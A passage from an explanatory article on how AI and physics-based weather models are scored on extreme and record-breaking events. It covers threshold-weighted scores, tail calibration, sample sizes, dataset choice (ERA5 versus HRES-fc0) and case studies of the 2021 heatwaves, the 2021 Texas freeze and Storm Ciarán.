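$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

If a score gives temperatures above 39 °C a weight of 1 and lower temperatures a weight of 0, only the forecast's probabilities for temperatures above 39 °C affect it. The score still includes every day, even those that stayed cool.

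Suppose the forecast is 36 ± 2 °C for each of fifteen days, and one day reaches 40 °C while the other fourteen stay below 39 °C. A forecaster who exaggerates predicts 39.9 ± 2 °C for all fifteen.

| Score (lower is better) | Forecast 36 ± 2 °C | Forecast 39.9 ± 2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score above 39 °C, hot day | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Brier score above 39 °C, each cooler day | 0.004 | 0.45 |
| Brier score, average of 15 days | 0.06 | 0.43 |
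| Threshold-weighted CRPS, hot day | 0.92 °C | 0.39 °C |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, each cooler day | 0.002 °C | 0.55 °C |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, average of 15 days | 0.06 °C | 0.54 °C |

The exaggerated forecast scores better on the hot day but clearly worse over all fifteen days. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the threshold-weighted CRPS likewise moved the best forecast back ahead of the extremist forecast. Where the weight is applied matters, because multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the score no longer proper. If only days above 39 °C counted, a forecaster would score best by forecasting a 100% chance of exceeding 39 °C every day.

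Single-value forecasts are harder to score fairly. Biegert and colleagues find that a threshold-weighted version of the squared error penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. With a threshold of 39 °C, forecasting 38 °C when 40 °C occurs gives a penalty of 1, while forecasting 40 °C when 38 °C occurs gives a penalty of 3. A heat-alert service would want to penalize misses more than false alarms.

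*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) converts each model's single-value forecasts into probabilities, using the outcomes that followed similar forecasts, and then applies the threshold-weighted CRPS. A model that always forecasts hot days 3 °C too low isn't penalized, provided its hottest forecasts still fall on the hottest days. The score therefore measures how much information the forecasts contain, not how well the raw forecasts would serve someone who took them at face value. The conversion also uses the same outcomes as the test, so corrections made to live forecasts may not do as well.

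### Calibration in the tail

Forecasters usually check calibration over all forecasts together. They note where each outcome falls within its forecast distribution, and if the forecasts are calibrated, each tenth of the distribution contains a tenth of the outcomes. Suppose the top 1% of the distribution contains 2% of the outcomes. The forecasts then give the worst events half their true probability, but the check shows only a small error because the top tenth holds about 11% of the outcomes instead of 10%.

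Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define a separate property for extremes. It has two parts, occurrence and severity, which for a fixed threshold $t$ are

$$P(Y>t)=\mathbb{E}[1-F(t)] \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(F_t(Y)\le u \mid Y>t\big)=u \ \text{ for all } u\in[0,1]$$

The first condition requires the average forecast probability of exceeding $t$ to match how often that happens. The second uses $F_t$, the part of the forecast distribution above $t$, rescaled to a total of 100%. Outcomes above $t$ must be spread evenly across the percentiles of $F_t$. Forecasts would meet the first condition but fail the second if they predicted the right number of days above 39 °C over a decade while giving 43 °C almost no chance on the days it occurred. Forecasts can also be calibrated in the ordinary sense without being calibrated in the tail.

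A good score does not guarantee that a forecast gets rare events right either. Allen and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that proper scores cannot reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, and they show that combining several scores does not solve this. The city example suggests why. The true chance of exceeding 41 °C is 0.62%. Forecasting that probability gives an expected Brier score of 0.00617, while calling the event impossible gives 0.00621, a difference of less than 1%. Yet if protection costs 0.5% of the loss it would prevent, the city would act only on the first forecast.

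The problem also affects AI ensembles trained on a proper score, such as AIFS-CRPS, which uses a version of the CRPS. This training would recover the true distribution if data were unlimited and the model could represent that distribution. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that real models meet neither condition. Training then produces a compromise between calibration and sharpness (how narrow the forecast distribution is).

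Wessel and colleagues tested three kinds of statistical model that correct wind-speed forecasts for the United Kingdom, from simple formulas to generative neural networks. None of them, including the more flexible ones, was calibrated for extreme winds. Penalizing tail miscalibration during training helped with the extremes but worsened overall calibration and performance. That trade-off might suit a storm-warning service but not a wind-farm operator who needs good forecasts every day. Van Velthoven and colleagues studied a different kind of system, global AI ensembles, and also found that some with good tail scores forecast record heat too often or too rarely.

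### How many events a test needs

Even the right score needs enough events. Suppose a provider wants to show with 95% confidence that its system misses fewer than 5% of extreme events. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching $n$ independent events in a row would be $0.95^n$. This first falls below 5% at $n=59$:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

The provider therefore needs 59 independent events with no misses, 93 with one miss, or 153 with three.

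The city's contract allowed three misses in 60 event days, or 5%. A system with three misses would pass, but by the same calculation its true miss rate could be as high as about 12%. The contract limits only the miss rate observed in the test, which is a weaker requirement than showing that the long-run rate is at most 5%.

Hot days also come in spells. If the 60 days belonged to 20 heatwaves of three days each, and a forecast tended to catch or miss a whole heatwave, the test would contain closer to 20 independent events. Even with no misses, the true miss rate could then be as high as 14%. Collecting 59 events would take about 30 years at two heatwaves a year, and almost 3,000 years for an event that strikes a town once in fifty years.

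Researchers often collect more cases by pooling many places, but neighbouring grid cells in one heatwave share the same weather and often the same forecast error. If the errors in $m$ cells all have correlation $r$ with one another, an average over them is only as precise as an average over

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent cells. For 100 cells and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

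Van Velthoven and colleagues studied land temperatures in 2022 on a 1.5° grid, with two readings a day. In 5,129 cases, a grid cell broke its heat record for the month, but only 28 of these exceeded the record by more than two standard deviations of the usual yearly variation. A single hot spell over seven cells for two days would produce that many. The researchers advise caution about results for records broken by this margin.

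Confidence intervals can hide how little average accuracy reveals about rare events. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues calculate their intervals by assuming that forecast scores are independent over space and time. They acknowledge that this assumption is not always realistic and that allowing for dependence would most likely widen the intervals.

Weighting a score toward extreme events does not make up for having few of them. In simulations with about five tail observations per test, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at identifying the correct forecast. The logarithmic score, an unweighted proper score, often did better because it used all the data.

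### Weather outside the training data

The theoretical argument against relying on learned models in unprecedented weather is that past data do not determine how a relationship continues outside their range. For example, air heats up faster over dry soil. Two networks could learn this equally well from the archive, but for soil drier than any in the archive, one might predict even faster heating while the other predicted no further increase. Comparing their training errors would not reveal this difference. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the equations in a physics-based model do not change when the weather passes a historical record. The model's approximations of processes such as cloud formation can still fail in unfamiliar conditions.

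This concern grows as the climate warms. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, land areas now set heat records several times more often than they would in a stable climate, so a network trained on past decades will have to forecast record heat more and more often.

A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but such temperatures are common in hotter countries, which a global model's training data also covers. The model might apply what it learned from those countries, although Britain's soils, coasts and terrain differ from those of Spain or Iraq. Experiments that remove storms from the training data test this kind of transfer directly.

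Record-breaking weather differs from out-of-distribution weather, which is unlike anything in the training data. An unusual combination of dry soil, wind and pressure could be new to a model without breaking any temperature record. The models in a comparison may also have been trained on different years, so the same local record can lie well outside one model's training data and only just outside another's.

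The reply does not apply to gray swans, which are physically possible events so rare that the training data contain no example from anywhere. A network's forecast of such an event depends on how the relationships it learned extrapolate beyond that data, and the forecast could be good or very bad even if the network's average error on past weather is low.

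## Tests on past record-breaking weather

Researchers cannot score forecasts of weather that has never happened anywhere, but many local records are broken every year. Five studies published in 2026 examine how well AI weather models forecast these records. The first concluded that physics-based models forecast them better than AI models do. The last two, published six months later, concluded that AI models are better, at least for heat. Much of the disagreement is over how to judge a forecast, and some is over how to define a record.

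These tests all use the same basic method. Researchers take about four decades of ERA5 data and find the most extreme value for each grid cell and calendar month. They then look for values beyond those records in a later year and check what each model had forecast. Because each month has its own threshold, a mild spell in February can set a heat record. The tests therefore show how models handle weather that is unusual for the place and month, which is only sometimes dangerous.

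### The case against the AI models

An earlier study, *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2024), compared Pangu-Weather and GraphCast with HRES on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. The AI models did marginally better, according to Biegert and colleagues. But events in the top 5% are not very rare. At one reading a day, a place has about 18 a year, so four decades of training data contain hundreds.

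In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published in *Science Advances* in April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested AI models on heat, cold and wind events that broke the records in ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. The models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, which chains three networks for successive parts of a 15-day forecast. The physics-based model HRES generally had smaller errors on these events. The AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and the larger the margin, the larger their errors. According to a summary by Van Velthoven and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI weather models have a structural limit when they extrapolate to unprecedented conditions. Zhang's team advised further testing before anyone relies on such models alone for early warning.

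In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, so the reference data differed. Anticipating objections to this, they also scored operational versions of the AI models and HRES against the same analysis. HRES still performed better, as Biegert and colleagues acknowledge.

Their other strong point is the number of records that the models forecast. This count covers every day, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma, which distorts scores on days chosen because a record fell. If a model seldom forecasts a record, people who take its output at face value will seldom get a warning of one. The errors also grow with the margin by which a record is broken, but this is weaker evidence, because an ideal mean forecast would show the same pattern.

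### Information in forecasts that are too low

In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues applied their recalibration method, which turns single-value forecasts into probabilities, to forecasts of record-breaking weather. The method assumes only that a higher forecast temperature never means a lower chance of heat. If a model forecasts 33 °C on ten days and the temperature reaches 36 °C on three of them, its forecast of 33 °C becomes roughly a 30% chance of at least 36 °C.

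The test covered 702 forecast starts in 2020, at 29,040 grid points and five lead times from one to ten days. After this recalibration, GraphCast scored better than HRES at every lead time on every kind of monthly record, including highs and lows of pressure and temperature and highs of wind and daily rainfall. The ranking of the models changed little as the threshold rose from ordinary weather to records, so the researchers found no sign that AI models lose their advantage at the extremes.

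These results are global averages, and they look much less decisive at single places. For values above the 99th percentile of past weather, FuXi had the best score in 28% of the combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%. But in about 97% of these combinations, no model was significantly better than all the others. With 702 forecast starts, only about seven cases per grid point would normally exceed the 99th percentile, which is too few to tell good models apart.

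A weather service would have to fit the recalibration to past years instead of the test year. When the researchers fitted it to 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES at the 99th percentile stayed largely the same. The method failed for records because it can only assign probability to values that occurred in the fitting years. It gave every new record a probability of zero, so the two models received identical scores.

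That seriously limits the June result as a reply to Zhang and colleagues. GraphCast's output does seem to contain information about coming records, but a service that wants to use it needs another method to extend the distribution beyond past values. The test closest to live use is also flawed. When Biegert and colleagues started the models from the operational analysis, GraphCast again generally beat HRES on records, but its developers had fine-tuned that version of the model on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year.

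### Misses against false alarms

In October, Biegert and colleagues published a second comparison, with Zhang, the lead author of the April study, as a co-author. It calculated the competing scores on the same forecasts. The models were HRES and operational versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, on a grid of about 28 km. All four started from the same analysis and were scored against it. None of the AI models had been trained on data from 2022, the test year.

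The table covers land outside Antarctica and pools all lead times. Each pair of numbers shows, for every 100 records that occurred, how many the model forecast correctly and how many false alarms it gave. The figures are calculated from the published miss rates and false-alarm ratios.

| Model | Heat: correct / false | Cold: correct / false | Wind: correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 / 99 | 51 / 43 | 38 / 62 |
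| GraphCast | 30 / 30 | 30 / 18 | 9 / 19 |
| Aurora | 27 / 11 | 35 / 10 | 10 / 5 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 / 18 | 6 / 4 | 4 / 14 |

HRES missed 47% of the heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not happen. Aurora missed 73%, but only 29% of the heat records it forecast were false alarms. All three AI models forecast far fewer records of every type than occurred, which confirms the count by Zhang and colleagues. HRES forecast about the right number of cold and wind records, but about 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred.

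Which of these is better depends on the user. Suppose someone takes protective action whenever a model forecasts a record, and each action costs $C$ and prevents a loss $L$. For every 100 heat records, a user of HRES acts 114 more times than a user of Aurora and prevents 26 more losses. HRES is therefore the better guide when

$$\frac{C}{L} < \frac{26}{114} \approx 0.23$$

For cold and wind records, the same calculation gives about a third. Heat alerts and evacuations usually have a much lower ratio, so people who used the raw output without adjusting it would do better with HRES. They could also lower the trigger for Aurora, for example by acting on forecasts within 2 °C of the record. The recalibration in the June study is in effect a systematic way of doing this.

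The ranking depended on the score, as these counts suggest. When the researchers scored only the cases in which a record fell, HRES generally did best, as Zhang and colleagues had found. On a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes false alarms and penalises them more than misses, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of the HRES error. After recalibration, the differences shrank. HRES led at some short lead times, and Aurora or GraphCast led at several longer ones. The models had roughly the same information about extremes and differed mostly in how readily they forecast them.

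The forecaster's dilemma alone does not quite explain the April result, because an ideal mean forecast would still beat an ideal single run of a physics-based model on the selected days. In the city with a forecast of 36 ± 2 °C, the ideal mean forecast has a mean squared error of 15.6 on days above 39 °C. The ideal single run has an error of 19.6 on those days, because its own scatter adds 4.

HRES did better, so something else must have helped it. It forecast too many heat records on land, and scoring only record days rewards that. This doesn't explain its lead on cold and wind records, where its counts were about right. The reference for scoring was also the analysis that HRES starts from, a choice that the researchers concede arguably favours it slightly. The remaining possibility, which Zhang and colleagues had in mind, is that AI forecasts near a record are even more muted than an ideal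 mean forecast would be. The published comparisons do not separate these explanations.

The result for heat also depends on counting only land outside Antarctica. When oceans and Antarctica are included, HRES missed 84% of heat records and Aurora missed 88%. HRES went from forecasting too many records to forecasting about a third as many as occurred, and Aurora had a smaller error than HRES even on record days. Restricting the test to land is reasonable because that is where heat kills people, but a general claim about how physics-based models handle unprecedented heat should also hold over oceans.

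### Ensembles and record heat

Both sides had so far argued about single-value forecasts, but weather services do not normally judge the risk of an extreme from a single value. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles instead. It tested two operational AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of the earlier GenCast), against the IFS ensemble. The forecasts covered land temperatures in 2022 at lead times from 12 hours to five days. Each month and hour of the day had its own record thresholds, so hot nights could set records too.

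Between 39% and 45% of the heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the raw IFS ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

WeatherNext 2 has 64 members and the IFS ensemble has 50, but this explains little of the difference, even though a larger ensemble is more likely to include the outcome. If 39% of records lie above all 50 independent members, at least 30% would still lie above all 64 members drawn from the same distributions.

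A model could capture more records simply by forecasting more heat everywhere, so scores that count false alarms matter here. At a lead time of three days, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score for records by 24%, and WeatherGen by 21%. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also about right on average. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as it predicted, compared with 1.48 times for the IFS ensemble. The IFS ensemble had too little spread near the surface, and temperatures were higher than every member forecast far more often than they were lower.

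This fault is well known, and weather services routinely correct it. Wessel and colleagues therefore added a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction. For each grid cell and lead time, they used forecasts from 2018 and 2019 to fit a normal distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble's mean and spread. With this correction, only 9–16% of records exceeded every member, about the same as for WeatherNext 2.

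Post-processing removed the most striking difference between the two kinds of model, partly because the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, about 1.4 times as many as occurred. Its Brier score for records was 14% better than the raw ensemble's, more than half the improvement that WeatherNext 2 achieved. A service that already corrects its physics-based forecasts would gain less from switching to AI than the comparison with raw forecasts suggests. Operational corrections are often more elaborate than this one, and the AI ensembles received none.

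The advantage also varied by region. In Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, WeatherGen improved on the raw IFS ensemble by only 1–2% for records, and WeatherNext 2 by 9–12%. Over Asia, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by more than 30% for extremes in general.

Results were worse when the forecasts were compared with weather station readings. At 5,778 stations, each with its own record, 62–63% of record temperatures lay above every IFS member and 50–52% lay above every member of the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles again missed fewer records than IFS, but they still missed about half. One likely reason is that a thermometer measures one spot, while the forecast describes a grid cell some 28 km across. The researchers used the nearest land cell without correcting it for the station. A city that bought either kind of forecast would need that correction before it could count misses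 as its contract requires.

### Far beyond the record

A value 0.1 °C above the old record is barely outside past experience. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured each case's depth, meaning how far it lay beyond the record, in units of the usual year-to-year variation of that month's extreme. If the highest July temperature in a place typically varies by 1.5 °C from year to year, a depth of two means 3 °C above the old July record. If AI models' predictions were capped near the most extreme past values, their performance should worsen as depth increases.

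The researchers compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble over land in 2022, at lead times from two to ten days. The four were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They scored the forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS, using ERA5 as the truth, and raised the threshold from the old record to a depth of two.

For heat, the AI models' advantage over the IFS ensemble grew with depth. Two days ahead, their scores were 18–34% better at the old record and 55–62% better at a depth of two. Ten days ahead, they were 2–10% better at the old record and 26–46% better at a depth of two. Judged on these results alone, the idea of a ceiling would be wrong.

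At the deepest threshold, however, only 28 heat records remained among several million combinations of place and time. With so few real events, the score depended heavily on how much probability each ensemble gave to deep records that did not happen. Two days ahead, the IFS ensemble forecast deep heat records 8.3 times as often as they occurred in ERA5. U-Cast and GenCast-mini also forecast them too often, by factors of 2.2 and 2.5, while ArchesWeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 forecast them only about two-thirds as often as they occurred.

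Van Velthoven and colleagues split the scores to see where the improvement came from. At the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain came from cases in which no record fell, compared with 54–58% for the other three models. At a depth of two, three of the four AI models did worse than the IFS ensemble on the 28 cases that occurred. U-Cast was the exception, but about 98% of its gain still came from the other cases. WeatherNext 2's whole forecast distribution scored 18% worse than the IFS ensemble's on those 28 cases alone.

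Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, and it would be valuable to a grid operator who pays for reserve power on every alarm. But the growing advantage with depth is little evidence that AI ensembles would have given a better warning of the most extreme heat. If anything, the 28 cases suggest their warning would have been worse, though these cases are subject to the forecaster's dilemma and may come from very few heatwaves.

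The evidence is better for cold. Two days ahead, all four AI models had lower losses than the IFS ensemble on the 203 deep cold records that occurred, so their gain came partly from better forecasts of the events themselves. The average threshold-weighted loss on those records was 0.38 °C for WeatherNext 2 and 0.74 °C for the IFS ensemble. With the threshold at the old record, the four models improved on the IFS score for cold by 34–41%. Unlike for heat, the advantage did not grow steadily as the threshold moved further beyond the old record, and ten days ahead U-Cast scored slightly worse than the IFS ensemble at the most extreme threshold.

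Results for wind were mixed. Two days ahead, three of the models scored 16–19% better than the IFS ensemble at the record, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At the deepest threshold ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse than the IFS ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast wind records more than five times as often as they occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the IFS ensemble at every threshold and lead time, yet its overall CRPS for wind two days ahead was 19.5% worse. A model can evidently be better than the IFS ensemble at records but worse overall, or the reverse.

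### ERA5 and HRES-fc0 disagree about records

In one October study the IFS ensemble gave heat records too little probability, and in the other it gave deep heat records eight times too much. The studies differ in grid, in the depth of the records, and in the data they treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues checked forecasts mainly against HRES-fc0, the zero-hour fields of the operational forecast, and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly against ERA5.

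The choice between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 matters only moderately for average weather, but it strongly affects which events count as records. Using thresholds from ERA5 for 1979 to 2017, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat over land in the ERA5 data for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 cases appear in both. That is about half of the ERA5 records, 40% of the HRES-fc0 records, and 29% of all cases that count as a record in at least one dataset.

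Much of the disagreement is geographical. HRES-fc0 has a finer grid than ERA5, so it represents mountains and coasts differently and has many more records there. It is also cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and warmer in parts of the Arctic. Since the old records come from ERA5, any constant difference between the datasets effectively shifts the threshold for a record. If HRES-fc0 is always 1 °C warmer than ERA5 in some valley, it will show "records" there in fairly ordinary years.

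The size of the effect depends on the study design. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid and one threshold for the whole month instead of one for each hour. They found fewer heat records in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5 (3,514 against 5,129) but more wind records (5,838 against 2,971). The percentage of records a model misses therefore means little without knowing the dataset, grid and hours used.

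An AI model reproduces the climate of its training data, including any biases. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen were fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. For the valley described above, they might forecast a 70% chance of a record. HRES-fc0 shows a record, so the forecast scores well against it, but ERA5 shows none, so the same forecast counts as a false alarm. Cases like this caused most of the two models' loss against ERA5.

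The loss was large enough to change the ranking. When scored against HRES-fc0, both AI ensembles beat the IFS ensemble for records at every lead time. When scored against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score at three days, but the AI ensembles were better at three and a half days, when it was daytime over most land. The original version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020. It clearly beat the IFS ensemble against ERA5 but was the worst model tested against HRES-fc0.

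A similar test by Van Velthoven and colleagues suggests that the April study's results may depend on the dataset used to measure forecast errors. They tested single-value forecasts for 2020, keeping the forecasts and the list of ERA5 temperature records fixed and changing only that dataset. Two days ahead, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against HRES-fc0. The reversal persisted for heat records that both HRES and the AI model had forecast, so neither missed records nor understated extremes can fully explain it.

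Zhang and colleagues' evidence that AI forecasts are too weak held up best for wind. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records at every lead time tested, regardless of which dataset was used to define the records or measure the errors. Its advantage disappeared in one comparison, which used records that both models had forecast and treated ERA5 as the truth. Scoring only observed records still favours models that forecast more extreme values.

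No calculation can determine which dataset is closer to the real atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues prefer HRES-fc0 because it has a finer grid, a newer forecast model and more observations. Their station test supports that choice, since the AI ensembles also did best there. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at a lead time of three days, and 19% better at three and a half days. The station readings are not fully independent of the two datasets, which both assimilate them, but neither AI model had trained directly on them.

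The researchers also applied a score that corrects for errors in the reference data. It treats each dataset in turn as correct and estimates how often the other misclassifies a record. The AI ensembles scored better either way. This is reassuring, but the correction treats disagreement between the datasets as random, when it is concentrated over mountains and along coasts, where a local user may care about it most.

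There is a fairly strong case that AI ensembles handle local temperature records at least as well as the raw IFS ensemble, though it depends more on the station results than on either gridded dataset. A buyer repeating the comparison should use local measurements both to define the record and to score the forecasts, as the illustrative heat-alert contract does. Defining the record from ERA5 but scoring forecasts against station measurements would reintroduce the threshold problem.

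### One year, a coarse grid and two variables

The three October studies all use 2022, mainly because forecasts from several AI models are available for that year and the models were not trained on it. That year was the third in a row with La Niña, which cools the central and eastern tropical Pacific. Van Velthoven and colleagues connect La Niña with the small number of heat records near the equator. The confidence intervals in these studies do not measure how much the results would change in an El Niño year. Wessel and colleagues, for example, calculate theirs by resampling blocks of days within 2022, so every resample draws on the same heatwaves and the same ocean conditions.

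A longer test is difficult because developers keep adding recent years to the training data, which improves the forecasts but leaves fewer years for testing. WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, but Wessel and colleagues measured records against data only up to 2017. Some of their 2022 "records" may therefore have been cooler than days from 2018 to 2021 in the model's training data for the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this by extending the baseline to 2021. Their records are still new only locally, and a global model may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a weakness in extrapolating beyond the training data.

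Gridded data also leave out much of what causes damage. Van Velthoven and colleagues and the June study used a 1.5° grid, whose cells are about 170 km across at the equator. Averaging over such a large area hides a city's hottest streets and a storm's strongest gusts. Van Velthoven and colleagues used data from midnight and noon UTC, so they would miss the afternoon peak in many time zones. All the studies score each grid cell and moment separately. An ensemble could get the probability of record heat right in every cell and still be wrong about whether the heat will last five days or cover a whole country. Hospitals and power grid operators need to know both.

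The evidence on raw forecasts covers only temperature and wind, and the evidence from weather stations covers only heat. The June study includes rainfall records, but only for recalibrated forecasts checked against ERA5, which is a poor guide to heavy rain. Temperature is the easiest of these variables to test because it varies smoothly and provides many cases. Wessel and colleagues warn that tropical cyclones and extreme rain may be too rare for the same statistical treatment. The studies also don't test combinations, such as high electricity demand during weak wind, which can strain a grid even when neither variable breaks a record.

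Forecasting systems have also changed since these tests. The 2022 IFS ensemble ran on a coarser grid than its successor, so it may have missed some records in mountains and along coasts. None of the five studies includes ECMWF's AIFS.

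## Case studies of single extreme events

Tests on past records score each grid cell and moment separately, while a case study examines an event as a whole. It can show that a forecast put a storm in the right place but got its winds wrong, or that it predicted the hottest afternoon correctly but not the hottest night. Case studies of several recent extremes have reached different conclusions about which kind of model is better.

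### North American heat and cold in 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest pushed temperatures to 49.6 °C, 4.6 °C above Canada's previous record, and killed more than 1,400 people. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, an early AI weather model from the chip maker NVIDIA. The AI models started from ERA5 and were scored against it at lead times of up to ten days. HRES started from its own analysis and was scored against HRES-fc0. None of the three AI models had been trained on data from 2021.

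In the grid cells nearest Vancouver, Seattle and Portland, the errors of all four models reached at least twice the size of a typical ten-day HRES error. Over the whole region during the three hottest days, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models up to 6.5 days ahead. It did not have this advantage in the same season of 2022, when there was no extreme heatwave. A city that issues heat alerts two days ahead would therefore have done better with HRES on average.

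The results for individual cities were less clear. GraphCast often matched HRES at short lead times, and both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather did better than HRES in early July, when the heat subsided. An average over the three hottest days excludes this period, though forecasts for it matter to officials deciding when to close cooling centres.

McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) re-examined the heatwave with a different set-up in *Extreme Weather Bench*, a benchmark of heatwaves, freezes, thunderstorm outbreaks, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain) from 2020 to 2024. They ran AIFS, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from the operational analysis and checked temperature forecasts against station readings where there were enough of them. Only AIFS beat HRES at every lead time on the event's highest temperature, and none of the AI models beat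 HRES on the warmest night. Hot nights make a heatwave deadlier because people cannot cool down, so a model chosen for its afternoon temperatures could still understate the danger.

McGovern and colleagues used the operational version of GraphCast, whose training data include 2021, so they did not test it on unseen weather. The value of the AIFS result as evidence about unprecedented heat also depends on which years AIFS was trained on.

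The ranking was different for the winter storm that hit Texas in February 2021, when power plants failed and grid operators ordered rolling blackouts. Pasche and colleagues used the same models and starting data as for the heatwave, and measured the cold by wind chill:

$$T_{wc} = 13.12 + 0.6215\,T - 11.37\,v^{0.16} + 0.3965\,T\,v^{0.16}$$

Here $T$ is the air temperature in °C and $v$ is the wind speed in km/h. At −10 °C with a wind of 30 km/h, the wind chill is about −20 °C. Forecasting the temperature 6 °C too high raises the predicted wind chill to −12 °C, while forecasting the wind speed a third too low raises it only to −18 °C. Temperature errors also caused most of the wind chill error in the real forecasts.

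In the grid cell nearest College Station, Texas, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had much smaller errors than HRES. FourCastNet had the largest errors, which sometimes exceeded 40 °C at long lead times. But even the better models were too warm several days ahead. Some forecasts for the most dangerous days were so mild or calm that the wind chill index was undefined. A grid operator using any of these models would have underestimated the demand for heating. McGovern and colleagues likewise found that all their models had trouble predicting the lowest temperatures of major freezes at longer lead times, though AIFS corrected its forecasts sooner than the other AI models.

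Pasche and colleagues also plotted the error for every combination of start date and forecast date. HRES errors tended to begin in one run and persist through it, which suggests a problem in the starting state. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather tended to be wrong about the same days regardless of when the run started. The researchers suggest that AI models may be unable to extrapolate to some extreme conditions even at short lead times, or that they may detect early signs of a storm that HRES misses. One storm is not enough to establish the cause, and the researchers had filled gaps in the HRES data with older runs, which may have affected the pattern. A newer run may fix errors that come from the starting state, but it will not help if the model cannot represent the event at all.

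A third case was a humid heatwave in South Asia in April 2023. None of the three AI models forecast humidity at the surface, so their output was not enough to properly calculate how hot it would feel, a problem that accuracy scores do not measure. Pasche and colleagues substituted humidity from a pressure level near the ground, which FourCastNet did not forecast either. With this substitute, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather underestimated the heat stress over Bangladesh by more than HRES did.

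### Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán killed at least 16 people in northern Europe in November 2023 and cut power to about 1.2 million households in France. In *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on the storm. All four AI models started from the same ECMWF operational analysis at midnight UTC on 31 October, 48 hours before the winds peaked.

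All the forecasts were accurate on the storm's path and central pressure, even though the pressure was the lowest England had recorded in a November storm. They were less accurate on its winds.

| | Lowest central pressure, 06 UTC on 2 November | Strongest wind at 10 m, 00 UTC on 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF analysis | 954 hPa | 34 m/s |
| ERA5 | 954 hPa | 30 m/s |
| Six physics-based forecasts | 950–953 hPa | 30–40 m/s |
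| Four AI forecasts | 951–955 hPa | 25–26 m/s |

HRES, one of the six physics-based forecasts, predicted 36 m/s. The AI forecasts were about a quarter below the analysis. Damage grows much faster than wind speed, and insurers often assume that losses rise with the cube of the amount by which gusts exceed a threshold. If that threshold were 20 m/s and the rule applied to the winds in the table, a forecast of 25.5 m/s would imply about 6% of the loss expected at 34 m/s.

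A forecast can get a storm's central pressure right and its winds wrong because wind depends on how steeply pressure changes from place to place. Charlton-Perez and colleagues found that the AI models reproduced the general shape of the storm, including its cloud and the high-altitude jet that strengthened it, but blurred the sharp front that wrapped around the storm's centre and missed the narrow band of very strong wind near it. Even when started a day later, with 24 hours to go, the models' strongest winds about a kilometre above the ground were still 4 to 8 m/s too weak.

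Training on squared error, which rewards blurred forecasts, is a plausible cause of this bias, although the researchers did not test it. The coarse grid of ERA5, the models' training data, also smooths out fine detail, but it is a less likely explanation. A physics-based forecast made with the ERA5 system on the same grid did not have the bias, and the AI winds were weaker than those in ERA5 itself.

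### From one storm to a thousand

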